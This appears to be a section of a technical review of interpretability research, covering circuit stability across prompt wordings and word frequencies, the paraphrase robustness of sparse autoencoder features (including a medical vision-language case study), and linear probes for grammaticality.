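Wu and colleagues argue that the circuit found for a task depends on the prompt's *template*, a sentence pattern with slots for different words. They took 1,000 prompts for one task in several templates, used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each prompt, and compared all the circuits with one another. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost none between circuits from different groups. They also found that circuits depended on the template in Pythia-160M and on two other tasks.

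Chance variation can't easily explain this pattern, since it would also have lowered the overlap within each group. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model has different circuits for different templates and that, because there are countless templates, finding one complete circuit for a task may be impossible. They regard the separate circuits as redundant because a person could solve all of these prompts with one procedure. Training models to use fewer nonzero weights didn't clearly help, because it raised the overlap between unrelated tasks as well as between templates.

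But different edges can do the same thing. Wu and colleagues rely mainly on overlap and don't systematically test whether the circuit from one template works on the others. They describe one case in which a circuit found on one prompt was supposed to encourage plural verbs but encouraged singular ones on another. One case isn't enough to tell how common this is. Overlap can also be very low without any change of template, since the two versions of EAP-IG whose circuits had an overlap of only 0.086 were run on the same task.

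### Rare words, common words and a shared core

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested directly whether circuits with different edges perform the same function. They kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were. In their main task, the input is five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again. The model should then repeat the target, whichever words are used.

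They sorted lowercase words into four bands by their frequency in Pythia's training data and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition mixed all the bands in proportion to frequency. They ran ACDC three times for each combination of the five conditions and five models, with new words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits seem at first to be specialised by word frequency. In all five models, two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In Pythia-1.4b, only 15% of the edges found appeared in every condition, and circuits found on common words reached 72% accuracy on rare words, while circuits found on rare words reached 92% on common words.

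Testing the circuits on other bands gave a different picture. Bayat Makou and colleagues started from a strict core, the edges found in all five conditions, added further edges from one band's circuit and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others:

transfer efficiency = average gain on other bands / gain on own band

A value near 100% means that the added edges help all bands equally, and a value near 0 that they help only their own.

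| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Circuit accuracy recovered by strict core | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% | 81% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% | 93% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% | 96% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% | 97% |

The largest model's circuits overlapped least but transferred best. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this *phantom specialization* because the circuits look specialised but do the same thing.

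The paper describes the added edges as those found in only one band, but this seems doubtful. In all five models, the gain on the band's own data matches the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit, yet the paper also reports that edges unique to one band contribute almost nothing. The added set probably contained every edge in the band's circuit outside the core. If so, the result shows that whole circuits transfer well between bands, which still supports the main conclusion, but it provides little evidence about the edges unique to one band.

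In every model above 70 million parameters, a less strict core, made up of the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions, recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the strict core lacked. This fits the idea of redundant routes. If ACDC keeps a different one of several equivalent edges each time, few edges will appear in every condition even though the circuits work in the same way. Repeated searches within a single band also fit this idea. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three searches, but each circuit was about as accurate on the other searches' data as on its own.

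The researchers also swapped hidden states between bands at the last token. In models above 70 million parameters, the output matched the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time, whether it came from the same band or a different one. These results are from the layer where the swap worked best, which was the last layer in two of these four models and close to it in the others. A last-token swap that late in the model works whatever mechanism produced the hidden state, so the results are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than the match rate suggests.

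Measured with the logit lens, predictions settled at a later layer for rare words than for common ones in all five models, and the difference was larger in the bigger models. Rare words may therefore go through the same circuit but need more layers.

### A smaller test on subject-verb agreement

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the core analysis on subject-verb agreement. The model had to choose between "is" and "are" after a subject and a second noun of the opposite number, so matching the verb to the nearest noun always gave the wrong answer. They again extracted 75 circuits but used three bands that they could match for word length for the main comparison.

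In that comparison, circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from the same band, and transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%. A circuit was at most 1.9 percentage points more accurate on its own band than on the others, and this advantage was statistically significant only in Pythia-410m. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered, on average, 99.6% to 103.8% of the circuits' accuracy.

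These results suggest that the models don't have one agreement circuit for common nouns and another for rare ones. If a model fails when a noun is replaced with a rarer synonym, a switch to a separate circuit is therefore an unlikely explanation. But every sentence in the replication had the same structure, so a circuit that matched the verb to the first noun would have produced the same results. The replication doesn't show whether the circuit tracks the grammatical subject.

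### A positive control: copying or a memorised mapping

A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small models to switch between two rules according to a cue, the first token of the prompt. With one cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy whatever came after it. With the other, it had to ignore the rest of the context and give the token's partner from a fixed table memorised in training. Prompts that differed only in the cue could have different right answers.

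Seven models learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the researchers checked whether the rules used different components. In six models, disabling the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not the memorised mapping, and disabling the MLP blocks in the same layers did the reverse. The researchers then ran the same search on these six.

| Comparison | Jaccard overlap | Transfer |
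|---|---|---|
| Same rule, repeated search | 0.789 | 99.9% |
| Different rules | 0.211 | −5.6% |

The first transfer figure is a circuit's accuracy on new data for the same rule, relative to its accuracy on its own data. The second is the transfer efficiency defined above, and its negative value means the edges specific to one rule slightly harmed performance on the other. Circuits of these sizes would have an overlap of 0.141 by chance, so the circuits for the two rules shared little beyond that.

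The control shows that the method can distinguish copying from memorisation when a model uses separate mechanisms for them. But this is an easy case, because the researchers designed the task to produce two mechanisms and excluded the model in which they weren't clearly separate. A large pretrained model might use a general rule and memorised patterns together, with many components contributing to both. The control doesn't show whether such a model has separate circuits for verbatim recall.

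The main experiment has other limits. It covers one family of fairly small models and two simple tasks. Its circuits don't distinguish between token positions, so two inputs could use the same edge at different positions without any difference in their circuits. This matters more for paraphrases than for word frequency, because paraphrases often move words around. The method also wouldn't detect whether a component did different things for different inputs. The experiment could reliably detect a circuit's advantage on its own band only if that advantage was at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

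### Weighing the two results

The template and frequency results are compatible because they come from different changes to the input. Replacing common words with rare ones keeps the sentence pattern, whereas a new template may move the subject or change how it is separated from the verb. The models could plausibly need different components to find the subject in a new template. The gap in overlap is also much larger between Wu and colleagues' two groups of templates than between frequency bands, where it was at most 0.032.

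Still, the frequency study shows why overlap alone can't establish that templates have separate mechanisms. The best evidence would come from using the edge-level test to measure how accurate each template's circuit is on every other template. If the circuits transferred well, Wu and colleagues' two groups would probably be alternative routes for the same computation. If they failed on each other's templates, as in the control, the case for separate mechanisms would be strong. The circuits may also transfer only partly, like Yao and colleagues' agreement circuit, which carried over to most altered sentences but worked much less well when an adverb was added.

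Another approach is to look for a circuit across several wordings together. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) averages the gradients of a model's weights over paraphrases of each prompt, finds the main directions that these averages share, and ranks components by how much they contribute to those directions. The method doesn't need corrupted prompts. In GPT-2 small, earlier researchers had already identified by hand all of its top ten components for a well-studied task. But averaging is designed to remove the effects of individual wordings, so the method is better suited to finding what paraphrases have in common than to explaining why one of them fails.

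### Checks before comparing circuits

Four checks are needed before researchers can interpret a difference between two wordings' circuits:

- **Repeated extraction.** They should run the search several times for each wording and keep the edges that appear in most runs. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, and five for models with a billion parameters or more. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples, a standard that their own average of 0.561 doesn't meet.
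- **A resampling ceiling.** The overlap between wordings means little without the overlap between repeated searches on one wording. Both comparisons should use the same number of prompts, circuits of the same size and the same search settings.
- **Transfer to every wording.** Each circuit should be tested on all the wordings with only its selected edges intact. The circuits also have to be small, since one that included every edge in the model would work on any wording the model can handle.
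- **A positive control.** The same procedure should find a difference where researchers already know that there is one. For paraphrases, a suitable control would be a model trained to handle two sentence patterns in different ways, ideally with some components in common.

The transfer test can also help explain flips. Suppose researchers find a circuit on prompts that the model answers correctly and then run it on the reworded prompts that the full model gets wrong. If the circuit alone gives the right answer, components outside it are probably pushing the model towards the wrong one. If the circuit fails too, it may depend on the original wording.

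## Sparse features before and after paraphrase

Tracing a circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks shows where a model processes something, but not what the activations there mean. Reading individual neurons doesn't help much, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. *Sparse features* are meant to be easier to interpret than neurons. If a model answers one wording correctly and another wrongly, researchers can compare which features are active for each.

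### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that researchers train on a model's hidden states, usually from one layer. It encodes the hidden state h as a list of feature activations f, then rebuilds the hidden state from that list:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The list f is much longer than h, but most of its entries are zero. Each feature has its own direction, a column of W_dec, and the rebuilt state ĥ is the sum of the active features' directions, weighted by their activations, plus a constant. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* gives the usual training loss (2026):

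loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The squared term penalises reconstruction errors, the sum penalises feature activity, and λ sets the balance between them. The function σ can be ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero; JumpReLU, which zeroes any score below a threshold learned for each feature; or TopK, which keeps only the k highest scores.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explores *transcoders*, which have the same form as autoencoders but predict an MLP block's output from its input. The reconstruction error is therefore replaced by ‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖², and the features describe what the block computes rather than what a hidden state contains.

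The sparse reconstructions before and after paraphrase are both approximations. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out that experiments on features can't detect anything in the remainder h − ĥ. They will therefore miss the cause of a flip if it lies there.

### Labels and surface cues

An autoencoder has thousands of features, so researchers usually have another language model write a short label for each one, based on the texts that activate it most. The label may not hold for other texts. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) examined features of Gemma-3-27B whose labels described content and which were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. These features failed to activate on the same content in Serbian up to four times as often as in an English paraphrase.

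A feature can also be labeled with an abstract property when it actually responds to a surface cue. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, selected features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Inserting a few associated words into ordinary text activated 45% to 90% of them, depending on the model, layer and dataset. For each of the rest, a language model wrote texts that contained no reasoning but activated the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate it. No feature passed all the tests.

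The penalty on activity may partly explain why sparse features can capture a cue in the wording but miss the meaning. Ma and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which the features' directions are at right angles to each other. The best activation for each feature is then the hidden state's component along its direction minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative, where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a cue contributes 3 along one direction, while the meaning contributes 1 along each of nine others. Both contributions have length 3, since √9 = 3. With λ = 2, the cue's feature has an activation of 2, and all nine of the meaning's features have an activation of zero. Real training is more complicated, but this is a reason to test a feature labelled "plural subject" on many wordings before trusting the label.

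### A candidate feature in a medical model

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, looked for a feature responsible for changed answers in MedGemma-4B, an open Google model that answers questions about medical images. Their dataset, FlipBank, contains 158 pairs of yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. The questions in each pair were about the same image and scored as very similar under a medical text model, but MedGemma-4B gave them different, unambiguous answers. The original answer didn't have to be correct, so some of these cases aren't flips in the strict sense.

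FlipBank is unrepresentative by design, because answers changed in only 0.16% of ordinary pairs. *PSF-Med* (2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, reports a rate of 4.8% to 6.7% for the same model and image collection, so the rate must depend heavily on how they select and count pairs. FlipBank can be used to study what accompanies a changed answer, but not to estimate how common the cause is.

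They compared the features as follows:

1. Run both questions with the same image and save the last token's hidden state at layer 17 of 34.
2. Encode both states with an autoencoder trained on the general-purpose Gemma model. It still explained 99.7% of the variance in MedGemma's hidden states.
3. Subtract one set of feature activations from the other.
4. Look for features that change a lot in many pairs.

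Feature 3818 stood out. In their main example, it went from inactive to strongly active:

| Question | Feature 3818 | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Is there pleural effusion? | 0 | 8.75 |
| Is pleural fluid present? | 268 | −0.625 |

The margin is the log probability of "Yes" minus that of "No", so the answer changed from a confident yes to a hesitant no.

### What does feature 3818 respond to?

Sadanandan and Behzadan varied the question while keeping the image and the medical finding fixed. The feature's average activation was 344.5 for questions about whether a finding was present, 169.5 for hedged questions ("Might there be pneumothorax?") and exactly 0 for questions about ruling it out. They concluded that the feature distinguishes presence from exclusion. But both questions in their main example ask about presence, and the feature was active for only one of them.

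*PSF-Med* instead describes the feature as a response to formal clinical language, with activations of at most 50 for casual questions such as "Does this show X?". The first paper contradicts this, reporting an activation of 296 for "Does this show pneumothorax?" and rejecting formality as the explanation. It also includes 30 pairs of formal and casual questions that received the same answer. The feature's activation changed in three pairs, and in two of those it was inactive for the formal question and active for the casual one, such as "Can you see any lumps in the lungs?". Neither label fits all of the data. These pairs also show that the activation can change by 140 or 185 units without changing the answer.

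### Does the feature change the answer?

A form of activation patching can test this by subtracting only the feature's change from the reworded question's hidden state:

h_patched = h_reworded − (f_reworded − f_original) · d

where f is the activation of feature 3818 and d is its direction. In the main example, this raised the margin from −0.625 to 2.0 and restored the answer "yes". It recovered 2.625 of the 9.375 points lost, or 28%. Ten random features recovered 8% on average, but the researchers had chosen ones that barely changed between the two questions, so there was almost nothing to subtract. A random direction of the same length would have been a fairer control.

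*PSF-Med* extends the test to all of FlipBank. The patch recovered 44.8% of the margin on average and fully reversed 23 of the 158 flips. On 158 pairs with consistent answers, it moved the margin by only 0.03, which the researchers take as proof that it targets the cause of the flips. But if the feature seldom changes in such pairs, the patch should have little effect on them even if it doesn't target the cause.

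Setting feature 3818 to zero for every question gives better evidence. This lowered the flip rate (the share of questions with at least one changed answer) from 15.6% to 10.8%, and accuracy from 78.2% to 76.9%. Zeroing a feature with similar average activation barely changed the flip rate (15.4%). So feature 3818 probably has some influence, though four other features with large changes also reduced the flip rate by at least 18% each.

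In the same test, rewriting each question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" only lowered the flip rate to 12.4%, which is hard to explain. Most originals and paraphrases should have become identical, and the model always chose its most probable answer, so flips should have nearly disappeared. The template didn't cover 12% of cases, but these would hardly account for the rate even if all of them flipped. Perhaps the rewriting often extracted different findings from the two versions. Until this is resolved, the other figures from the test are less certain too.

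### Training for consistency

Sadanandan and Behzadan then tried to repair the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They added these to layers 15 to 19, around the feature, and trained them on 500 pairs with the loss

loss = difference between the two answer distributions + error on the correct answer

The second term turned out to be essential. Without it, the model learned to answer "Yes" to everything, which is perfectly consistent but right only about half the time. With both terms, the results on new questions were:

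| Image collection | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 14.6% | 4.4% | 84.2% | 82.3% |
| PadChest | 13.6% | 7.8% | 66.4% | 69.4% |

The loss of accuracy on MIMIC-CXR is three questions out of 158 and could easily be chance. The training used only MIMIC-CXR images, so the improvement on PadChest, a Spanish collection, suggests that the benefit of training carries over to some extent.

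The repair worked, but feature 3818 didn't help the researchers find the best layers to train. Training layers 15 to 19 reduced the average difference in margin between paraphrases by 80%. Training layers 0 to 10 reduced it by 86%, and training a randomly chosen range, layers 5 to 9, reduced it by 84%. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that early changes stop the difference from arising, while the feature only shows where it becomes visible. This explanation is plausible, but it also means the repair's success is not evidence that the feature caused the flips.

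A model can also give consistent answers to reworded questions because it may be relying too little on the image. *PSF-Med* reports that the larger MedGemma-27B changed its answers about half as often as the 4B model on reworded questions about whether a finding was present. But 85% of its answers stayed the same with a blank image in place of the X-ray, compared with 66.4% for the smaller model.

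### How many features survive an ordinary paraphrase?

A large change in one feature is less remarkable if paraphrasing changes many features. Karne measured this in Gemma-3-27B with 300 English sentences and paraphrases that people had checked. The features active at the last token had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.63, which means about 12 shared features when each sentence has around 15. The overlap was 0.39 between English sentences and Russian paraphrases, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences in the two languages, so some features seem to track meaning across very different wordings.

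Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 66% to 73% of the most active features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models stayed the same when one word was replaced with a synonym. A share of 70% corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of 0.7/(2 − 0.7) ≈ 0.54.

Some features drop out after a paraphrase only because a TopK autoencoder keeps just the k highest-scoring features. A feature whose score falls from 1.02 to 1.01 can lose its place to one that rises from 1.01 to 1.02. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that paraphrasing removed 94.1% of the active features closest to the cutoff and 0.6% of those furthest from it. Rare features were affected most. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered their chance of surviving a paraphrase from 0.645 to 0.497, even though reconstruction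 improved. Training the autoencoder to keep features ranked above their competitors recovered about nine percentage points. A feature's disappearance is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the information.

### Searching for the worst case

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked how low the overlap could go. They compared the top 20 features before and after three kinds of rewording in five model families. These are some of their results, averaged over layers:

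| Model and network | One synonym | Many synonyms | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B, autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

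For GPT-2's autoencoder, the fall from 0.37 to 0.13 means that the number of shared features drops from about 11 out of 20 to fewer than 5. The transcoder is more stable than the autoencoder in GPT-2 but less stable in Gemma 2.

These figures describe the worst cases found by a search, not typical paraphrases. Ladner and Althoff recorded a word's hidden state in many paraphrases of a sentence and used the lowest and highest value of each number in it to define a box around all the recorded states. They then searched the box for the point whose top 20 features overlapped least with the original's. The search may have missed a point with even less overlap, so the figures are upper bounds on the lowest overlap in the box.

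The box also contains points that may not correspond to any sentence. For example, if two paraphrases have the hidden states (0, 1) and (1, 0), the box also includes (1, 1). Real paraphrases may therefore preserve more features than the table suggests. Heavier rewording also makes the box larger. By the researchers' cautious estimate, 5,336 of the 131,072 features in the first layer of Llama's autoencoder could be either active or inactive in the one-synonym box, compared with 131,037 in the box for full rewrites. Some of the decline across the table probably comes from the larger box.

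### What verification guarantees

Ladner and Althoff also calculated guaranteed limits on the autoencoder's errors. They call an autoencoder δ-equivalent to the model if

|hᵢ − ĥᵢ| ≤ δ for every number i in h and every h in the box

A verification program computes a guaranteed upper bound, δ, on the error. Searching for large errors shows how small δ could be. In layer 1 of GPT-2, the guaranteed bound was below 1, about as large as the changes that rewording caused in the hidden states. Both the bound and the errors found by searching grew in later layers, so the trend isn't just a result of cautious calculation.

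Retraining the layer-6 autoencoder to keep the whole range of possible errors small lowered the guaranteed limit on error by about 90% and reduced the average number of active features from 74.4 to 13.9. But it made the autoencoder less accurate close to the original sentence. In a very small box, the median limit was 30.4, up from 11.0 before retraining.

Retraining did little to stabilise the features. Only two or three of the original top 20 were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 throughout the box, though others might stay too. The measure is also less meaningful after retraining, because only about 14 features are active and the top 20 must often include inactive ones. The guarantees cover one layer at a time, and Ladner and Althoff can't yet combine them into one for the whole model.

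They attribute the remaining instability to GPT-2 itself, whose next-token prediction changed for 21% of the one-synonym paraphrases. If the model computes something different, a faithful autoencoder should show different features. But a different next word isn't necessarily a mistake, since many words can continue a sentence from Wikipedia. Comparing the overlap for paraphrases that changed the prediction with the overlap for those that didn't would show how much of the instability comes from the model.

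## Probes for grammaticality

Researchers have also asked whether hidden states separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in general. If a single direction separated them across agreement errors, wrong pronouns and scrambled word order, memorised wordings would be a poor explanation. But to represent grammaticality, the direction would also have to measure more than how probable or sensible a sentence is.

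### Probability mixes grammar with meaning

Most tests of a model's grammar compare probabilities within minimal pairs. The model passes if it gives "The keys are" a higher probability than "The keys is". *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Katzir, 2023) objects that language models have no notion of grammaticality apart from likelihood. People can tell that a sentence is unlikely but correct, or common but wrong. Katzir gave ChatGPT the opening "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday" and asked whether "are" or "destroys" was the better next word. ChatGPT chose "are", which is ungrammatical but frequent. Katzir accepts that later models may do better on such examples, but maintains that the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality is "entirely foreign" to them.

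The example isn't a well-controlled test, because "are" and "destroys" lead to sentences with different meanings. "Destroy" against "destroys" would be fairer. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why this matters. They treat a sentence s as the result of a message m that the speaker wants to express and a variable g, which is 1 if the speaker expresses it grammatically and 0 if not:

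P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

The sum runs over all messages and both values of g. If errors are rare and about equally likely for every message, then for a minimal pair

log P(grammatical) ≈ log P(m)

log P(ungrammatical) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

where ε is the probability of an error and A is roughly constant. Subtracting one line from the other removes the message, so the comparison depends only on the error.

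If sentences are not paired by message, a difference in the probabilities of their messages can easily outweigh the effect of a grammatical error. Suppose an error makes a sentence 1,000 times less probable, and one message has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and another of 10⁻¹⁵. The grammatical sentence is more probable in both pairs (10⁻¹⁰ against 10⁻¹³, and 10⁻¹⁵ against 10⁻¹⁸). But the ungrammatical version of the common message is 100 times more probable than the grammatical version of the rare one.

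This is also how Hu and colleagues answer Leivada, Dentella and Günther, who argue that if probability reflected grammaticality, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, since people can judge a sentence on its own. Hu and colleagues predict that no such threshold exists, even for a model that knows the grammar. In their tests on English, GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B chose the grammatical sentence in about 80% of pairs. With the sentences pooled, the AUC never exceeded 0.75, even with corrections for length and word frequency.

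Probabilities can reveal grammatical knowledge when the sentence pairs are well matched. They don't show whether the model distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in general, because it could get the agreement pairs right with one heuristic and the pronoun pairs right with an unrelated one.

### Training on corrupted sentences

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, looked for these representations with a probe trained without any examples from linguists. They took 50,000 sentences from newspaper text and old books and damaged each by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring words. Deletion, for example, turned "What is his usual food, Nelly?" into "What his , Nelly?" They trained a logistic probe to tell the originals from the damaged versions using the hidden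 state of the last token, usually a punctuation mark. They used held-out sentences of the same kind to choose the layer, and the middle layers generally worked best.

The probes were tested on three English benchmarks, BLiMP, CoLA (single sentences from linguistics publications) and SyntaxGym. The results are for six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest 95% confidence limit among the models.

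| Test | Sentence probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, accuracy on pairs | 0.75–0.80 | 0.80–0.88 |
| BLiMP, AUC without pairing | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA, AUC | 0.62–0.70 | 0.74–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, AUC | 0.49–0.56 | 0.55–0.71 |

The probes improve on probability most for unpaired sentences, where probability does badly. For subject-verb agreement, they chose the right sentence in 88% to 97% of pairs, compared with 79% to 88% for probability. They did worse than probability on ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the listener can fill in (71% to 78% against 82% to 89%). The comparison favours the probes somewhat, since they were trained on tens of thousands of labelled sentences and the probability score used none. But the damage in those sentences was crude, such as a randomly inserted word, and few BLiMP errors look like that. Probes trained on BLiMP also recognised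 the damaged sentences, with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.98.

The probes don't seem to measure plausibility. On pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", where both sentences are grammatical, they did worse than sentence probability. Their scores also correlated only weakly to moderately with probability (0.09 to 0.47, depending on the model and benchmark).

The probe could still have learned to detect single improbable tokens, even though its output has a low correlation with the probability of the whole sentence. Inserted words and wrong verb forms both produce a token to which the model assigns low probability, and averaging over the sentence largely hides that token's effect. The plausibility result is some evidence against this explanation, but "battle" is only mildly unexpected after "The actor won the". Comparing the probe with the surprisal of each sentence's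 least expected word would be a stricter test.

### One direction for many kinds of error

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, asked how far a probe trained on one kind of error works on others. They used mass-mean probes on the last layer of 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. For 40 of BLiMP's 67 sets of sentences, they could mark three places:

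| Region | Token in "These dogs like/likes to jump." | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-critical | dogs | Control, since nothing is wrong yet |
| Critical | like / likes | The error becomes certain |
| Final | . | The model has read the whole sentence |

Before training a probe, one study subtracted each token's average hidden state from all of that token's hidden states, so that the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising words like "likes".

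They compared each probe with *null probes*, trained the same way but with shuffled labels. A probe counted as successful if its accuracy over 100 runs was significantly higher than the null probes' and at least 5 percentage points higher on average. They based the 5-point threshold on the pre-critical region, where there is nothing for a probe to detect and the probes scored between 2.62 points below and 1.65 points above the null probes.

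Li and Kim trained a probe on each of the 40 sets and tested each probe on all 40, for 1,600 combinations per model and region. Every model had some successful probes at the critical and final regions. At the final region, the success rate ranged from 7.81% for the smallest Pythia model to 94.38% for Llama-3.1-8B, and larger models generally did better. In a separate experiment, probes trained on a mixture of examples from linguistics papers and a textbook succeeded on 13.4% to 94.0% of BLiMP's 67 sets.

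However, a probe can count as successful without being very accurate. In the five models with the strongest results, average accuracy on English was only 66.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Wang and colleagues' probes were more accurate, probably because they used logistic regression and chose the best layer.

Li and Kim conclude that the signal is general, since removing all combinations within one grammatical phenomenon lowered the success rate by only 4.06 points on average at the critical region and 2.20 at the final one. But those combinations make up only about 13% of the total (212 of 1,600, going by their list of sets), so removing them could not change the average much. The drops imply a success rate around 31 points higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena at the critical region, and around 17 at the final one.

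Accuracy was also higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena, by 14.0 points at the critical region and 6.64 points at the final region. Perhaps the model first represents the particular kind of error and then, by the end of the sentence, something closer to general grammaticality. Sets about the same phenomenon also resemble each other in length and vocabulary. These similarities explained part of the variation in accuracy, but accuracy remained well above the null level after Li and Kim adjusted for them.

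### Probability, plausibility and truth

To check whether their probes relied on sentence probability, Li and Kim trained them on grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. This reversed the usual relationship between probability and grammaticality, so a probe that had learned probability should fail on ordinary test sentences. The largest drop in any model was 3.19 points, and some models improved.

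They also tested the probes on 26 sets that contrast other properties, including whether an event is possible, whether a statement is true and how easy a sentence is to imagine. Grammaticality probes succeeded on 11.2% of these tests, and probes trained on the other properties succeeded on 11.5% of the grammar tests. Probes trained on one grammar set and tested on another succeeded 55.9% of the time on average. Grammaticality therefore overlaps somewhat with the other properties, mostly with those in a few of the 26 sets.

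A further experiment removed the overlap. If θ is the direction of a grammaticality probe and φ the direction for another property, then

θ_new = θ − (θ · φ / ‖φ‖²) φ

contains nothing of φ. For example, if θ is (3, 4) and φ is (1, 0), θ_new is (0, 4). When φ was the average direction for all the non-grammatical properties, or the one most similar to θ, the probes worked about as well as before. When φ was the average of 26 grammaticality directions from other sets, they could no longer tell good sentences from bad. This is better evidence for a shared distinction than the success rates, because it suggests that probes for different errors depend on the same part of the hidden state.

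Probes trained on plausible sentences also did almost as well on nonsensical ones, losing an average of 1.06 points when the test sentences combined verbs with unsuitable nouns.

### Transfer to other languages

Both studies found that probes trained on English can work in other languages, though not in every model. Li and Kim tested German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin in five models. In the two Llama models, the English probes did only slightly worse than probes trained on the tested language, but in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B they did much worse.

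In Wang and colleagues' largest model, Gemma-2-9B, the English probe had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.83 in six other languages, including Swedish and Japanese, compared with 0.47 to 0.66 for sentence probability. In Llama-3.2-1B, the English probe's AUC was only 0.57 to 0.68. Probes trained on one of the other six languages transferred even worse in that model, with AUCs of 0.49 to 0.60. A probe that depended on particular English words couldn't produce the Gemma results, but one that detected unexpected words might, because that signal could be common to all languages.

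### Control tasks and memorised words

A probe with enough capacity can learn a task by itself, using the hidden states only to recognise words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the hidden states of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the *control task*, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can only do well on this task by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

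| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes look equally good on the real task, but the larger network could have reached its score largely by memorising words. Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but it was more selective there (31.4).

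Later work questioned the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that in a control task "love" is always a noun or always a verb, unlike in real English, so the task rewards pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels given the hidden states. This measure also reflects how hard the labels are to learn and doesn't require tuning the probe's size. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) prompts the language model itself to supply the labels. This method scored 74.48% on random labels, but other tests in the same study suggested that it learned little by itself, so a high control score doesn't always indicate a bad probe.

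Researchers still use the idea, but adapt the control to the cue they suspect the probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

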